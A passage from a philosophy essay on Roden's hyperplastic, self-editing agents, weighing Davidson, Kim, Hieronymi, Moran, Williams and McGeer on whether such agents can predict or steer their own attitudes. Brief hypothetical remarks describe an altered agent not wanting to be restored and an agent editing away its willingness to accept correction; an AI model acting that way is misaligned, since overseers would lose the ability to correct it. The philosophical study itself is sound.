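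Roden would do better to keep a thin form of self-maintenance, in which the agent protects its own hyperplasticity. A process that reliably protected this one ability through every change would differ from the weather in a way that an observer could in principle check without ascribing any beliefs to it. Wennemann might still refuse to call it an agent. But his refusal wouldn't help someone who had to live beside it, because talk of belief and desire would be just as useless for predicting what it did. Roden's claim about the usefulness of such talk therefore doesn't depend on whether the process is called an agent.

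### Moral status

Roden says humans may reasonably give one another more moral consideration than they give the other creatures they know about, but it doesn't follow that nothing very unlike human life could matter morally. He concludes that nobody has a basis for settling the moral status of posthumans in advance, because nobody knows how strange they might be. He had already suggested in 2010 that radically nonhuman beings couldn't be evaluated by principles such as personal autonomy. In the chapter on Brandom, he says that people who want to do serious posthuman ethics need to make posthumans or become posthuman.

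He acknowledges the problem with this in his 2018 article. People can't decide whether to become posthuman without settling who has a say, and becoming posthuman would change who that is. A simpler objection is that anyone who makes a being to find out whether it was right to make it will get the answer too late. People can also settle some questions conditionally. They can know now that it would be wrong to torment a hyperplastic agent for fun if it could suffer, even if they have no idea whether it could.

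Wennemann would say that the main question already has an answer, because what he calls the pure part of ethics covers any being of a kind capable of agency, whatever it is made of. Hyperplastic agents would be persons if, and only if, they could govern themselves by reasons. He also argues that persons must limit themselves if personhood is to survive in a posthuman age. An unlimited series of choices could make it impossible to act rationally. He calls this predicament "the despair of possibility", a phrase from Kierkegaard. An agent that can always change what it cares about looks like an extreme case of it. A defender of personhood could therefore advise people against becoming hyperplastic without knowing what that would be like.

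But the appeal to kinds works badly for agents that rewrite themselves. It allows Wennemann to count newborn babies as persons, because they belong to a kind capable of agency even though they can't yet reason. An agent that rebuilt itself every night might not belong to any kind for long. If it could answer for itself on Monday but not on Tuesday, Wennemann would have to say whether it was the same person, temporarily unable to do so, or no longer a person at all.

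Brinkmann (2024) argues that there are good reasons to keep the notion of personhood despite posthuman claims, but that psychology has, with some notable exceptions, failed to develop illuminating ideas of what persons are.

Personhood can't be the only source of moral status, since most people think it wrong to torture a dog even though a dog can't answer for its conduct. A defender of the view can accept this and still use personhood to decide who has duties, makes promises and deserves blame. A hyperplastic agent that was not answerable to reasons would then have no duties, but it would have claims on others if it could feel pain. Davidson's case against psychophysical laws would not stop anyone from finding out whether it felt pain, since pain, unlike belief, is not something people have for reasons. The signs of pain might still be hard to learn if the agent constantly rebuilt itself.

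## Whether the lack of strict laws leaves an agent unable to predict its own mind

An observer would look for rough generalisations to learn the signs of pain in such an agent, which is how people learn most of what they know about minds. Roden denies that a hyperplastic agent could use such generalisations to predict its own beliefs and desires. The lack of strict laws rules out only exceptionless deductions, so his case rests mostly on the further premise that rough generalisations fail once an agent's design keeps changing.

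### What rough generalisations can do

In *Mental Events*, Davidson compares statements linking the mental and the physical to the sentence "All emeralds are grue". Something is grue if it is green and people observed it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and they did not. Every emerald examined before t is grue, but this is no reason to expect emeralds first examined after t to be blue. Davidson thinks that mental and physical terms are badly matched, as "emerald" and "grue" are.

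Davidson then says that the comparison needs serious modification. Grue emeralds give no support to a prediction about the next emerald. But if one kind of mental event has usually accompanied one kind of physical event, "this often is a good reason to expect other cases to follow suit". He denies only that anyone could refine such rules into strict laws.

The rules need not be especially loose, either. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) told critics who thought he was attacking psychology that its predictions may be as precise as those of many other sciences. He assumed that meteorology and geology were in practice much less precise than a good deal of work on perception. Psychology differs from other sciences because its looseness can never be eliminated, however small it becomes.

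In "Thinking Causes", Davidson insisted that he had denied only that there are strict laws, and that this was consistent with the mental depending on the physical. The paper appeared in Heil and Mele's *Mental Causation* (1993), alongside Kim's "Can Supervenience and 'Non-Strict Laws' Save Anomalous Monism?".

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor agrees with Davidson that rough generalisations are useful, although Fitz and Gumm (2010), in *Anomalous Monism*, name him and Kim as the most notable critics of Davidson's theory. Fodor argued in "Special Sciences" (1974) that the laws of sciences such as geology and economics have exceptions that those sciences can't fully describe in their own vocabularies. One of his later examples is that a meandering river erodes its outer bank. It won't if the river dries up or somebody lines the bank with concrete, and geology has no terms for everything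 that might interfere. The rule is still a good guide for anyone choosing where to build a house beside a river.

An agent could lack strict laws about its own mind and still predict it as well as forecasters predict rain. That would be accurate enough to make it worthwhile to keep describing the agent in terms of belief and desire.

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. The law covers exchanges made with wampum, banknotes and cheques, which have nothing of physical interest in common, so it still holds when people change what they use as money. Similarly, the rule that agents avoid what they fear might still hold for a hyperplastic agent that had rebuilt its brain and completely changed what its fear physically consisted of. But to predict itself from the rule, the agent would also have to know which of its new states was fear, and it would lack this knowledge.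 If a country issued new money every night, Gresham's law could still hold there, but a visitor who knew the law would not know which pieces of paper were money that morning.

Roden's difficulty is therefore mainly about rules for inferring mental states from physical ones. Physical change alone is less of a threat to rules for inferring one attitude from another, though the agent could make little use of these without knowing which attitudes it had.

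### Whether the rules fail when the design changes

Roden argues that the rules leading from the physical to the mental hold only for one phase of the agent's existence, and that the agent "cannot assume" they will extend into the next. The grue example fits quite well here. All the agent's evidence about which mental states go with its physical states comes from before its latest alteration, just as all the evidence about emeralds came from before t. If the agent has rebuilt everything, the old evidence may be useless.

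But humans also need some reason to think their rules will go on holding, and a hyperplastic agent might well have one. Suppose it has rebuilt its sense of direction overnight. It can use its physical map of itself to check how far the effects spread. If they don't reach the systems it used yesterday to think about milk, yesterday's rules about milk have as much support as they did before.

The agent could also keep a record of its alterations. Suppose it has altered itself 200 times, each time predicting which of its main beliefs would survive, and was right 180 times. It then has some reason to be about 90% confident in its next prediction. This generalisation is about redesigns, so it can hold even though no two of the designs are alike. Similarly, insurers can predict how many of their customers will have accidents even though every customer is different.

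To block this, Roden would have to assume that the way the agent changes also changes, so that its record from one period is no guide to the next. Some agents might be like this. But this is a much stronger assumption than that the agent's design changes, and Roden gives no argument that it holds for hyperplastic agents in general. The experiments with self-editing coding agents also count against treating every large change as a fresh start, because edits kept helping after researchers swapped the underlying language model.

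An agent's psychology could be extremely complicated and still be predictable in most situations the agent meets. William Child argued that rules about reasons need more contextual detail than any law could include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a full statement of the conditions under which a struck match lights would be just as unmanageable. People who strike matches still know what to expect.

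Roden's extra premise is therefore true of an agent that makes sweeping changes with no discernible pattern, but not of every agent that often makes sweeping changes.

### A man-made person

Roden concludes that an agent that changed too much for any of its old rules to apply would have no reliable way to predict its future psychology from its future physical form. A thought experiment in "The Material Mind" (1973), reprinted in the same volume, suggests a way to do this without any psychophysical rules.

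Davidson imagines scientists who understand the human body completely in physical terms. They build a copy of a man out of water and other common materials, and call the copy Art. Nobody could tell that Art was artificial by watching, prodding or talking to him. His makers can explain each of his movements by physics, including exactly how a pinprick causes him to jump away and make a sound like "Ouch!"

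Art's builders can physically describe each event in his mental life, one at a time. Davidson argues that this would not give them a physical equivalent of a general description such as "believes that Beethoven died in Vienna", which could apply to any number of people in any number of conditions. They built Art by copying a body, without using any laws connecting bodies with beliefs. To find out whether he has this belief, they must interpret what he does, as they would with anyone else.

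His makers might try to find the meanings of his words inside him. Suppose they discover exactly which patterns of light and sound make him say "That's a whale". They would still need to know what he would say if he learned that the thing in the water was not a mammal. That depends on what he means by "mammal" and on whether he thinks he is looking through the wrong end of a telescope. Even if they knew the mechanism, they would still have to interpret him, as people already have to interpret one another.

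Instead of setting up experiments, they could take Art apart and work out what he would do in any completely specified situation. Davidson considers this shortcut unimportant, since they would still have to interpret the whole pattern of Art's "observed (or predicted) behaviour".

The shortcut is unimportant for Davidson's purpose of showing that psychology doesn't reduce to physics, but it is very important for Roden's, because it means that somebody who can predict behaviour physically can interpret it before it happens. A hyperplastic agent could take a design it was considering, calculate how an agent built that way would act and speak in a few thousand situations, and ask what such an agent would have to believe and want. If it concluded that the redesigned agent would no longer resent a particular person, it would have predicted an attitude without using any law or rule that connects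 circuits with resentment.

Roden has already granted half of this, since he allows the agent to infer the physical results of its alterations, and an agent's movements are physical events. He cannot object here that nobody could interpret the predicted behaviour, because that is one of the conclusions his argument is supposed to establish.

In "Mental Events", Davidson says that even if someone knew the whole physical history of the world, "it would not follow" that he could predict a single mental event described as mental. This claim concerns what physical knowledge can do by itself, so it doesn't rule the method out. A person who could also interpret people would have something that the physical history doesn't supply.

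The method has limits. Interpretation needs a large pattern of behaviour, so the agent would have to calculate what its successor would do in many situations, including some that would never arise. An agent could make fine changes to itself without having enough computing power for this, though the two abilities would probably go together. The agent must also be able to recognise its successor as a thinker. Davidson counts the fact that Art has the insides of a man as part of the evidence that he thinks, and says that any important difference under the skin might make observers hesitate. If they found a radio receiver inside Art and someone elsewhere sending the signals that moved him, they would stop ascribing thoughts to him. An unfamiliar design might raise similar doubts for the agent, even if the successor's predicted behaviour seemed to make sense.

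### Three switches

An agent's physical state can determine what it believes even when an obvious rule about its beliefs fails. For example, a very simple agent might have three switches and count as believing that Lima is the capital of Peru when at least two are on.

| First switch | Second switch | Third switch | Has the belief? | If the first switch is then turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Yes | Keeps the belief |
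| On | On | Off | Yes | Loses it |
| On | Off | On | Yes | Loses it |
| On | Off | Off | No | Still lacks it |
| Off | On | On | Yes | Already off |
| Off | On | Off | No | Already off |
| Off | Off | On | No | Already off |
| Off | Off | Off | No | Already off |

Suppose the agent has turned off its first switch twice while holding the belief, and lost the belief both times. It might conclude that turning off this switch removes the belief. That rule holds in two of the three states in which the agent has the belief and the first switch is on. It fails when all three switches are on, because the other two are then enough to maintain the belief.

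This fits what Davidson says about dependence in "The Material Mind". Any two states that differ in belief also differ in their switches, but no single switch accounts for the difference in every case. The agent could avoid mistakes by using the complete table, which has only 8 rows. But with 300 switches, the table would have about 2 × 10^90 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no agent could write it down.

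The example shows dependence on context, but it does not show anomalism, because it contains a law. "At least two switches are on" is an exceptionless condition for the belief, stated in the language of switches, and Davidson denies that real beliefs have any such condition. An agent that discovered this condition would no longer need the table. Likewise, if the larger agent held the belief whenever at least 151 of its 300 switches were on, one short sentence could replace all 2 × 10^90 rows of its table.

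To get closer to Davidson's picture, suppose nobody has a formula for the "Has the belief?" column. An interpreter fills it in a row at a time by considering everything the agent would say and do in that state. She may change an entry later if further evidence shows that another reading makes better sense of the agent as a whole. No short formula is sure to match all her entries, but one might match nearly all of them, which would make it a useful rule of thumb.

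The size of the table also matters less than it first seems, because an agent considering one alteration needs only the row for the state that the alteration would produce. The agent could fill in that row by calculating its successor's behaviour and interpreting it, as Davidson's scientists could with Art.

### Whether dependence brings laws with it

Kim argued that Davidson could not accept supervenience while rejecting psychophysical laws. If Kim is right, Roden's starting point is unstable, because he assumes that mental life depends on the body but that nobody can infer one from the other.

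The argument turns on how strong the dependence is. On a weak version, any two things that are physically alike are also mentally alike, but only within the world as it actually is. This leaves open how something physically the same would have thought if the world had been different. Kim regarded this as too weak to deserve the name of dependence. On the strong version, where □ means "necessarily", M is any mental property and P is some physical property,

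□ ∀x [ Mx → ∃P ( Px ∧ □ ∀y ( Py → My ) ) ].

On Kim's account of how the mental depends on the physical, anything with a mental property also has some physical property that guarantees it, so nothing could have the physical property and lack the mental one. Each guarantee is a connection from the physical to the mental with no exceptions. Kim concluded that real dependence brings one such connection for every physical condition that is sufficient for an attitude.

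An agent choosing between changes to itself seems to need the strong version, because it has to compare what it would believe after each of several changes, most of which it will never make.

Davidson can accept much of this. "Mental Events" allows that some physical description might apply to exactly the things that have a given mental property, although constructing it could involve "a lengthy and uninstructive alternation", a very long list of physical conditions joined by "or". In the switch example, the list would begin "the first and second are on and the third is off, or the first and third are on and the second is off". Davidson objects that such a list isn't a law. According to "The Material Mind", scientists look for connections that their instances support. A complete description of somebody's body may have only one instance in the history of the universe, so it gives nobody a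 reason to expect anything about a second.

It isn't obvious that a connection needs several instances to be a law, and Kim's argument may well show that Davidson's position is less lawless than he made it sound. But the argument gives the agent little practical help, because it shows that the rows of the table have fixed entries without showing what those entries are. An agent about to enter a completely new state can't look up the entry for that state, since nobody has recorded it yet.

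Still, this changes the kind of difficulty Roden has found. If strong supervenience holds, the agent is ignorant because it hasn't worked something out, and no gap in nature would stop it from doing so. How much it could work out depends on its skill, its time and the size of the changes it makes to itself.

The table would also need columns for the agent's past if Davidson is right that a thinker's history helps determine what its thoughts are about. These would make the table longer but not obviously harder to use, since a hyperplastic agent could keep very good records of its past.

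### Small changes to a familiar state

A hyperplastic agent can make its changes as small as it likes, so it could start from a state it understands and change it slightly rather than jump to a completely new design. Whether this helps it predict its own mind depends on how its attitudes are distributed across its physical states.

Whether a belief will survive a small change is easier to predict in a larger and more complicated agent. The agent with 300 switches believes Lima is the capital when at least 151 of them are on. Of all the believing states in which a particular switch is on, only about 9 per cent have exactly 151 on, and only in those does turning that switch off remove the belief. An agent that knew nothing of the threshold could use the rule "changing one switch will leave this belief alone" and be right about nine times in ten, if all such states were equally likely. In the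 agent with three switches, the belief survives the same change only one time in three.

But small steps help only when physically similar states tend to be mentally similar. If somebody had filled in the belief column by tossing a coin for each row, a neighbouring state would be no more likely than a distant one to contain the same belief, so the smallest change would be as risky as the largest.

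Human brains must be more like the first case, because brain cells die all the time and people seldom lose a particular belief as a result. An agent that arose from human technology would probably start out this way too. It might later redesign itself into something more like the coin-tossed table, but it would have no obvious reason to choose a design in which any small fault could change any of its beliefs.

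Small errors can add up. Suppose an agent correctly predicts the effects of 99 per cent of the small changes it makes to itself. If it makes 100 changes in a row without checking, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 37 per cent chance of being right every time. Its mistakes need not accumulate if, after each change, it can find out what it now believes and correct its picture of itself before going on.

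### Trying a change and undoing it

A hyperplastic agent could try a change to itself without having to predict the effects. It could store an exact description of its present structure, make the change, see what it now thinks, and restore the old structure if it doesn't like the result. Roden does not discuss this possibility, although his agent seems well equipped for it, since being able to make arbitrarily fine changes should include being able to reverse them.

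Trying changes in this way would make a psychological Agenda usable. An agent that wanted to stop resenting its sister could try one change after another until the resentment had gone. It could not try 2 × 10^90 changes, so it would have to start with those that seemed promising. Even a poor rule of thumb is good enough to start a search.

A trial can also lead to a genuine prediction. Suppose an alteration removed the resentment, and the agent then restored itself. If it makes the same alteration again, it will be in the same physical state as before, so by supervenience it should have the same attitudes. As with any repeated experiment, the match isn't quite exact. An agent that remembers the trial differs physically from one that hasn't had it, so it would have to wipe the memory and leave itself a note, or trust that such a small difference wouldn't matter. Its surroundings and past would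 also have changed slightly.

Trying out an alteration also has practical dangers. The altered agent might give away its savings, and restoring its old structure would not bring the money back. It might also not want to be restored, because an alteration that removed its resentment could also remove its interest in what it used to care about, as happens to the characters in Bakker's story who turn down their guilt. The agent could guard against both problems by setting a timer to restore the old structure automatically and keeping the altered version away from anything important until then. Some effects would still take longer to appear than any reasonable trial would last, such as a belief that survives for a week and then fades.

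A more serious problem is that the agent has to interpret itself after the change, which may have altered how it interprets. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity judges what makes sense by her own standards, "all by our own lights", as Davidson puts it. Suppose a change leaves the agent as resentful as ever but alters what it counts as resentment, so that it now calls its coldness towards its sister good judgement. It examines itself, finds no resentment, and keeps a change that its earlier self would have recognised as a failure.

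The agent has several ways around this, at least for limited changes. It can leave alone the parts of itself that it uses for interpretation while it alters the others. Later, it can alter those parts and keep the rest fixed, using its settled understanding of its other attitudes to check whether the new interpreter produces sensible results. The agent is still hyperplastic because it remains able to alter everything, even if it doesn't do so all at once.

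The agent could also leave itself as it was and make an altered copy. The original could then interpret the copy, either by talking to it or by calculating its behaviour in advance, as with Art. If the copy had lowered its standards, that could not mislead the original. This works only if the original understands what the copy says and does, which it might not if the copy were far more intelligent or had replaced all its concepts.

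Roden's argument is most convincing when the agent alters everything at once and keeps neither an earlier version of itself nor a part that stays fixed. Nothing is then left that can compare the new state with the old one in the old terms. Records don't fully solve the problem, because the new agent has to interpret them too. But the problem comes from changing the interpreter together with what it has to interpret, and it would arise even if there were strict psychophysical laws that the agent had not yet discovered.

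### If reduction succeeded

If Davidson is wrong, and the agent knows strict psychophysical laws for every design it might adopt, it can plan its alterations in terms of attitudes. But it could also stop talking about attitudes, since it could aim directly at the exact physical condition for each one. Roden discusses only how an agent might lose the intentional idiom because there are no such laws, but an agent might also give it up because the laws made it unnecessary.

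The example of the switches suggests why an agent might keep describing itself in terms of belief. "It believes that Lima is the capital" is a short description of an enormous number of physical states. An agent that replaced it with a list of those states could no longer say briefly what they have in common. Physicists explained the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules, but people still set their heating by temperature because that is what they want to control. The case for keeping the language of belief is stronger when the physical description is long and untidy. If the description were as simple as "at least 151 switches are on", the agent could easily use that instead.

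The agent also has reason to keep describing itself in terms of belief and desire because these descriptions help explain its actions. Davidson thought that explanations by reasons "explain less than the best explanations in the hard sciences" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But they pick out, from all the causes of an action, those that show why it made sense to the agent. A complete physical account of why the agent wrote to its sister would include the state of its power supply and the temperature of the room. Even if its mental states could be reduced to physical ones, an agent that wanted to know whether it had written out of kindness or guilt would still have to pick out the relevant causes.

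The laws might also hold for only one kind of physical structure at a time. Kim thought that reduction was likely to succeed in this way, with one set of laws for human brains and others for octopuses or machines. An agent that changed its design would then need a new set of laws for each design. An aim written in the physical terms of an old design might refer to nothing in the new one, or to something different, while "Don't resent my sister" would apply to both designs. An agent that rebuilt itself often would therefore have more reason than a human does to state its long-term aims in terms of attitudes, because the physical terms would keep going out of date.

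All this assumes that the agent still cares about its attitudes. If it cared only about how much power it used or how quickly its circuits ran, it could state those aims in physical terms from the start. It would then have little use for the language of belief and desire in planning its alterations, even if it knew every psychophysical law.

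## Whether beliefs about oneself are predictions or decisions

Somebody else could record the agent's past changes to itself, or calculate how its successor would behave, just as well as the agent could. People rarely find out about themselves in this way. If a friend asks Maria whether she will be on the last train, she answers by deciding whether to catch it, not by counting how often she has caught it before.

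Roden treats "I will keep b unless I find evidence against it" as a prediction, which the agent could always make false by modifying itself. If the statement is more like a decision, a hyperplastic agent may not need the generalisations that Roden says it lacks.

### Deciding and predicting

Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), distinguishes expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how the speaker would justify them. "I'm going to be sick" is normally an estimate, with the feeling in the speaker's stomach as evidence. "I'm going for a walk" normally expresses an intention, which the speaker would justify by explaining what is good about walking. Hampshire and Hart, in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958), argued that someone who has made up her mind can be certain what she will do without any such evidence about herself.

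Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, traces the difference between predicting and deciding to two questions. A player who expects to lose a match has asked whether she will lose, and anybody could ask this about her. A player who throws a match has asked whether *to* lose, which only she can settle. Both believe they will lose, but the first bases this on her opponent's skill and the second on what she would gain by losing.

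An agent can predict what it will do without having decided to do it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, but his belief doesn't make him walk. To make him walk intentionally, they have to make him decide to walk. Similarly, a hyperplastic agent that could perfectly predict its own physical movements would still have to decide what to do, and it would need some way of thinking about what was worth doing.

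Hampshire and Hart thought that a person who already knows from evidence what she will do has nothing left to decide. Hieronymi disagrees, and seems to be right. Suppose a woman's close friend tells her she will end up adopting a child, and she completely trusts the friend's judgement. She still has to think it through, because she doesn't yet see the reasons her friend expects to convince her. As she comes to see them, she will probably become more confident in the prediction. So an agent could forecast its decisions and still make them. But this also means that an agent can't ignore a forecast just because it has made a decision, especially if the forecast is that its next edit will undo that decision.

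### From "do I believe it?" to "is it true?"

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) applies a similar idea to beliefs. In an example Moran takes from Gareth Evans, someone asks a man whether he thinks there will be a third world war. The man answers by thinking about armies and alliances, as he would if asked whether there will be a war, and doesn't need to examine his own mind. Moran calls the question about belief *transparent* to the question about the world.

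A person can learn whether he believes there will be a war by thinking about armies. *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi, 2006) explains this by arguing that to believe something is to be committed to its truth, so that other people can fairly ask for one's grounds and point out inconsistencies. Brandom also treats beliefs as commitments, but he makes them depend on a community. A person who concludes that there will be a war takes on this commitment, and so makes it true that he believes there will be one.

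Moran contrasts this with a person in psychoanalysis who accepts, on her analyst's evidence, that she feels betrayed. When she considers what happened, she can't see that anybody betrayed her. She knows about her attitude only as she might know about a stranger's, which Moran calls estrangement. An agent that learned what it believed only by inspecting its circuits would always be in her position. But a hyperplastic agent can also ask itself whether Lima is the capital of Peru and find out what it believes by answering, which requires no law connecting circuits with beliefs.

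On this account, the agent doesn't need to watch itself to learn "I will keep b unless I find evidence against it", because holding a belief is partly treating a question as settled until something relevant turns up. An agent that said Lima was the capital of Peru, but was ready to drop the claim for no reason, would hardly have settled the question.

Philosophers disagree about whether making up one's mind explains self-knowledge. Campbell and Greenberg (2023), in *Mental agency and rational subjectivity*, describe someone who studies the evidence to judge whether there will be a third world war and concludes that there will. She then thinks in horror, "Surely there won't be!", but checks the evidence again and reaches the same conclusion. She knows that her horrified thought wasn't a judgement, even though it came while she was trying to make one. If she knows this because she chose which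 judgement to make, she must be able to believe things by choice, which is implausible. If she knows it because judgements feel different from cries of horror, her activity adds nothing to the explanation.

This objection suggests that an agent needs some capacity to tell its judgements from its other thoughts. A hyperplastic agent could damage that capacity by editing itself, and might then no longer know what it had concluded. Campbell and Greenberg don't claim that the objection is conclusive, and it doesn't contradict Evans's observation.

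### Reconsidering a belief and deleting it

Hieronymi distinguishes two kinds of control that people have over their beliefs. Suppose a woman believes that the drive to the airport takes forty-five minutes. She learns that she will have to leave at rush hour and concludes that it will take longer. She changed her belief just by thinking about the traffic. Hieronymi calls this *evaluative control*.

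People have *managerial control* over cars and coffee cups, which they move about to suit their purposes. They can have it over beliefs too. Someone who can't sleep because she is worried about whether her friends got home through a storm may phone them to acquire a belief that will let her sleep. Philosophers have also imagined pills and surgery that would produce a belief directly.

People exercise these kinds of control for different reasons. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he is guilty. But suppose a bad liar will die unless she testifies convincingly that he is innocent. This gives her an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, but no reason to think he is. If she finds this reason convincing, she will come to believe only that the belief would be good to have, and will then have to find some way of producing it in herself.

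A hyperplastic agent could face this choice over its belief that a friend betrayed it by showing its letters to a rival. The belief makes it miserable. It could reconsider by asking whether the friend did it. It might notice that the rival quoted a letter written after the friend had given back her key. If this convinces the agent that she is innocent, its belief has changed. Its brain must have changed too, since the mental supervenes on the physical, but the agent didn't need to know how.

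The agent could instead delete the belief. Its reason would be that the belief is painful, which has no bearing on whether the friend betrayed it. It would have to find a physical alteration that removed this belief and left the rest of its mind as it wanted, so it would face Roden's difficulty in full. Even if it succeeded, it might find the letters next week, work out who had a key, and conclude again that its friend had betrayed it. To prevent this, it would have to destroy the letters or keep editing itself.

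Hieronymi points out that people can control ordinary objects only because they know that they behave in regular ways. Roden argues that a hyperplastic agent would lack this kind of knowledge about its own attitudes. This argument concerns managerial control, and it doesn't show that the agent couldn't change its mind by thinking. Roden might reply that the Agenda lists only aims for physical alterations, so it still couldn't usefully include "stop believing that my friend betrayed me". But the agent could also have plans outside its Agenda, such as finding out what happened to its letters.

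The two kinds of control can also work together. In *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, Gertler describes a thinker who struggles to bring her belief into line with her reasons. She uses the case to challenge the view that attitudes people form directly from reasons are their own in some special way. A hyperplastic agent might be convinced that its friend was innocent and still find itself hiding its letters from her. It could then try to edit out the remaining suspicion, and the resulting trust would seem to be as much its own as trust formed directly from reasons.

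Hieronymi argues that intentions work the same way. An agent may see that an intention to retaliate would deter attackers, but see no reason to retaliate if attacked. It can't form the intention just because having it would be useful. It could give itself a reason to launch its bombs by rigging them to explode at home otherwise. Omohundro's agent manages its own attitudes more directly by giving itself a desire for revenge, and it has to know which edit will produce that desire.

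### Whether an agent could install beliefs at will

An agent might want to install a belief as well as remove one. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), Bernard Williams argues that no creature could acquire a belief simply by willing it, because beliefs "aim at truth". People can't blush at will either, but that is just a fact about how human bodies work.

A Harvard seminar handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), finds two arguments in the passage. One is that a person who set out to produce a state in herself regardless of whether it was true couldn't seriously think of that state, beforehand, as a belief. The other concerns what she could think afterwards, and goes roughly as follows:

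1. If I can acquire beliefs at will, I must be able to know that I can.
2. To know this, I must be able to know of some present belief that I acquired it at will and still hold it on that basis.
3. Whatever I acquire at will, I acquire regardless of whether it is true.
4. I can't take something to be true while knowing that I hold it regardless of whether it is true.
5. So I can't acquire beliefs at will.

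The main objection comes from Jonathan Bennett, who imagines a community called Credam. Its members occasionally think it would be good to believe something and then will themselves to believe it. They can do this only with claims they already had some evidence for, and they immediately forget doing it. If someone later tells a Credamite where his belief came from, he either rejects this or loses the belief. Each Credamite knows that he sometimes acquires beliefs at will, although he can never identify which ones, so step 2 is false.

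Hieronymi accepts that Bennett's example defeats Williams's argument as he states it, but she still thinks his conclusion is right. In her view, Credamites don't believe at will. They *make themselves* believe, very quickly and without using any other means. A Credamite who wills himself to think his friend is loyal does so because the belief would be pleasant. If he succeeds, he will have to answer the different question of why he thinks she is loyal, and the pleasantness of the belief doesn't answer it. Producing the belief and holding it therefore remain separate, however quickly one follows the other.

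A hyperplastic agent can accept that it will never believe at will, since it only wants to make itself believe. Williams's argument still implies a limit on what it can do. Suppose the agent installs, purely for comfort, the belief that its friend is loyal, and records this in a log. When it reads the log, it can no longer treat the belief as a reliable guide to what its friend is like. It will have to find some evidence, give up the belief, or erase the entry.

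The limit does not apply to every belief that an agent installs in itself. An agent that copies the capitals of the world into its memory from a good atlas does so because the atlas is likely to be right, so it can read its log and go on believing that Lima is the capital of Peru. The argument also does not threaten beliefs that the agent acquired by looking or reasoning. The fact that it could have installed such a belief gives it no more reason to doubt it than a Credamite has to doubt most of his beliefs.

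An agent that often installed comforting beliefs in itself and kept no log would be worse off, because any of its beliefs might be one of them. It could test a suspicious belief against others, but those might be installed too, so doubt could spread through much of its mind. The doubt would come from how the agent had used its power to change its beliefs, not from the power itself. An agent that wanted to get things right would therefore have a good reason to keep records.

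Williams's argument does not rule out deleting beliefs, however. It concerns acquiring a belief, which the believer must then be able to regard as true, and a deletion produces no new belief that would have to meet this requirement.

### Self-descriptions that come true

A person who says "I'm on your side" is often doing more than reporting a fact about herself. She gives other people something to hold her to, and she may try harder to be loyal because she has said it. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, builds an account of folk psychology on this. In her view, folk psychology is mainly a practice through which people shape their minds to fit shared standards, rather than a way of detecting states they already have. These standards include what to believe on given evidence and what to do given one's beliefs and desires.

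McGeer compares understanding other people to playing chess. A beginner learns the rules and then, through practice and correction, learns to think as a chess player does. She can then often see what her opponent is planning, because they both follow the same rules and strategies. If her opponent moves a rook diagonally, she tells him that rooks don't move like that, rather than looking for a new theory that would predict the move. McGeer thinks people can predict one another for similar reasons, and that they have to keep correcting one another for this to continue.

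The account also explains why people usually speak with authority about their own minds. McGeer writes that a person has "maker's knowledge" of her attitudes because she makes her description of herself true. De Bruin, Jongepier and Strijbos (2015) point out in *Mental Agency as Self-Regulation* that this differs from Moran's picture of a person who consciously deliberates on her own. The regulation McGeer has in mind is often indirect and unconscious, and it involves other people.

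A hyperplastic agent could live up to what it said about itself by changing its own structure as well as its behaviour. A human who has promised to be more patient has to count to ten, and apologise when she fails. The agent could also alter itself by trial and error until it no longer lost its temper, so "I am a patient person" might start as an aim and become an accurate description.

This gives talk of beliefs and desires a use that Roden doesn't consider. If McGeer is right, people become predictable partly by holding one another to what they say they believe and want, rather than finding one another predictable before they begin to talk this way. Hyperplastic agents could do the same, and might do it better than humans.

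A self-altering agent that says "I am patient" could also cheat by changing what it counts as patience and continuing to shout, instead of becoming patient. In McGeer's account, other people guard against this, as a chess player guards against an opponent's illegal moves, but this works only while the agent still accepts correction. McGeer says that a chess player's insight into her opponent fails when one of them stops following the rules, and an agent could edit away its willingness to follow them. Her account therefore shows how self-altering agents could stay intelligible to one another if they wanted to, but it doesn't show that they would want this.

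### Keeping a commitment through later edits

Roden has a good reply to all these accounts. An agent can settle what it believes now by thinking about the evidence, but it can't settle what it will believe after editing itself in the same way. For a commitment to last, the agent has to know which edits would preserve it, so it still has to predict what its edits will do.

Hieronymi's remarks support this reply. She thinks that people are entitled to rely on their decisions without first checking how reliable they are, but only until something shows them to be wrong. She also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who treats his decision to stop gambling as if it settled the future without further effort. A decision needs what she calls "ongoing upkeep". A person usually maintains a decision by remembering her reasons for it and continuing to act on them. The hyperplastic agent must also avoid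 edits that would destroy the decision.

An agent that couldn't tell which edits these were would be like Hieronymi's Professor Procrastinate, who knows that if he agrees to write a review he won't finish it. He would do better to turn the review down, however firmly he resolves to finish it. The agent might likewise have to refuse to make promises. If an edit led it to break a promise, it couldn't excuse itself by comparing the edit to a stroke, because it chose to make the edit. Someone who promises to drive a friend home and then gets drunk has let the friend down, even though she didn't decide to break her promise.

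The agent can also commit to putting off any edit whose effects it doesn't understand until it has kept its promise. This takes less knowledge than predicting every edit's effects, since the agent only has to recognise which edits it understands well enough. But it works only if the agent is willing to wait, and Roden can reply that such an agent gives up much of what hyperplasticity offers.

An agent can also recover beliefs that an edit erases. If it no longer believes that Lima is the capital of Peru, it can look in an atlas and form the belief again. If it has forgotten that its friend is innocent, the dates on the letters will still point to her innocence. The agent can therefore expect that, on most questions it takes up again, it will believe whatever the evidence supports. For this expectation to be reasonable, the agent needs to know only that it will still have access to the evidence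 and be able to weigh it, not which edits preserve each of its thousands of beliefs. This is still a forecast, and a sufficiently drastic edit could make it false, but the agent has far less to protect than if it had to preserve every belief separately.

Deleted desires are harder to recover than deleted beliefs. One of Roden's examples is an agent that might delete its desire to sail round the world. If it did, reading an atlas would not restore the desire. The agent could read in its log that it once wanted to go, and reasonably still not want to. Roden's conclusion is therefore more plausible for what such an agent will want than for what it will believe. On Omohundro's argument, the agent has a reason to protect the desire, but it still has to know which edits would remove it, and it can't work that out by thinking about how much it wants to sail.

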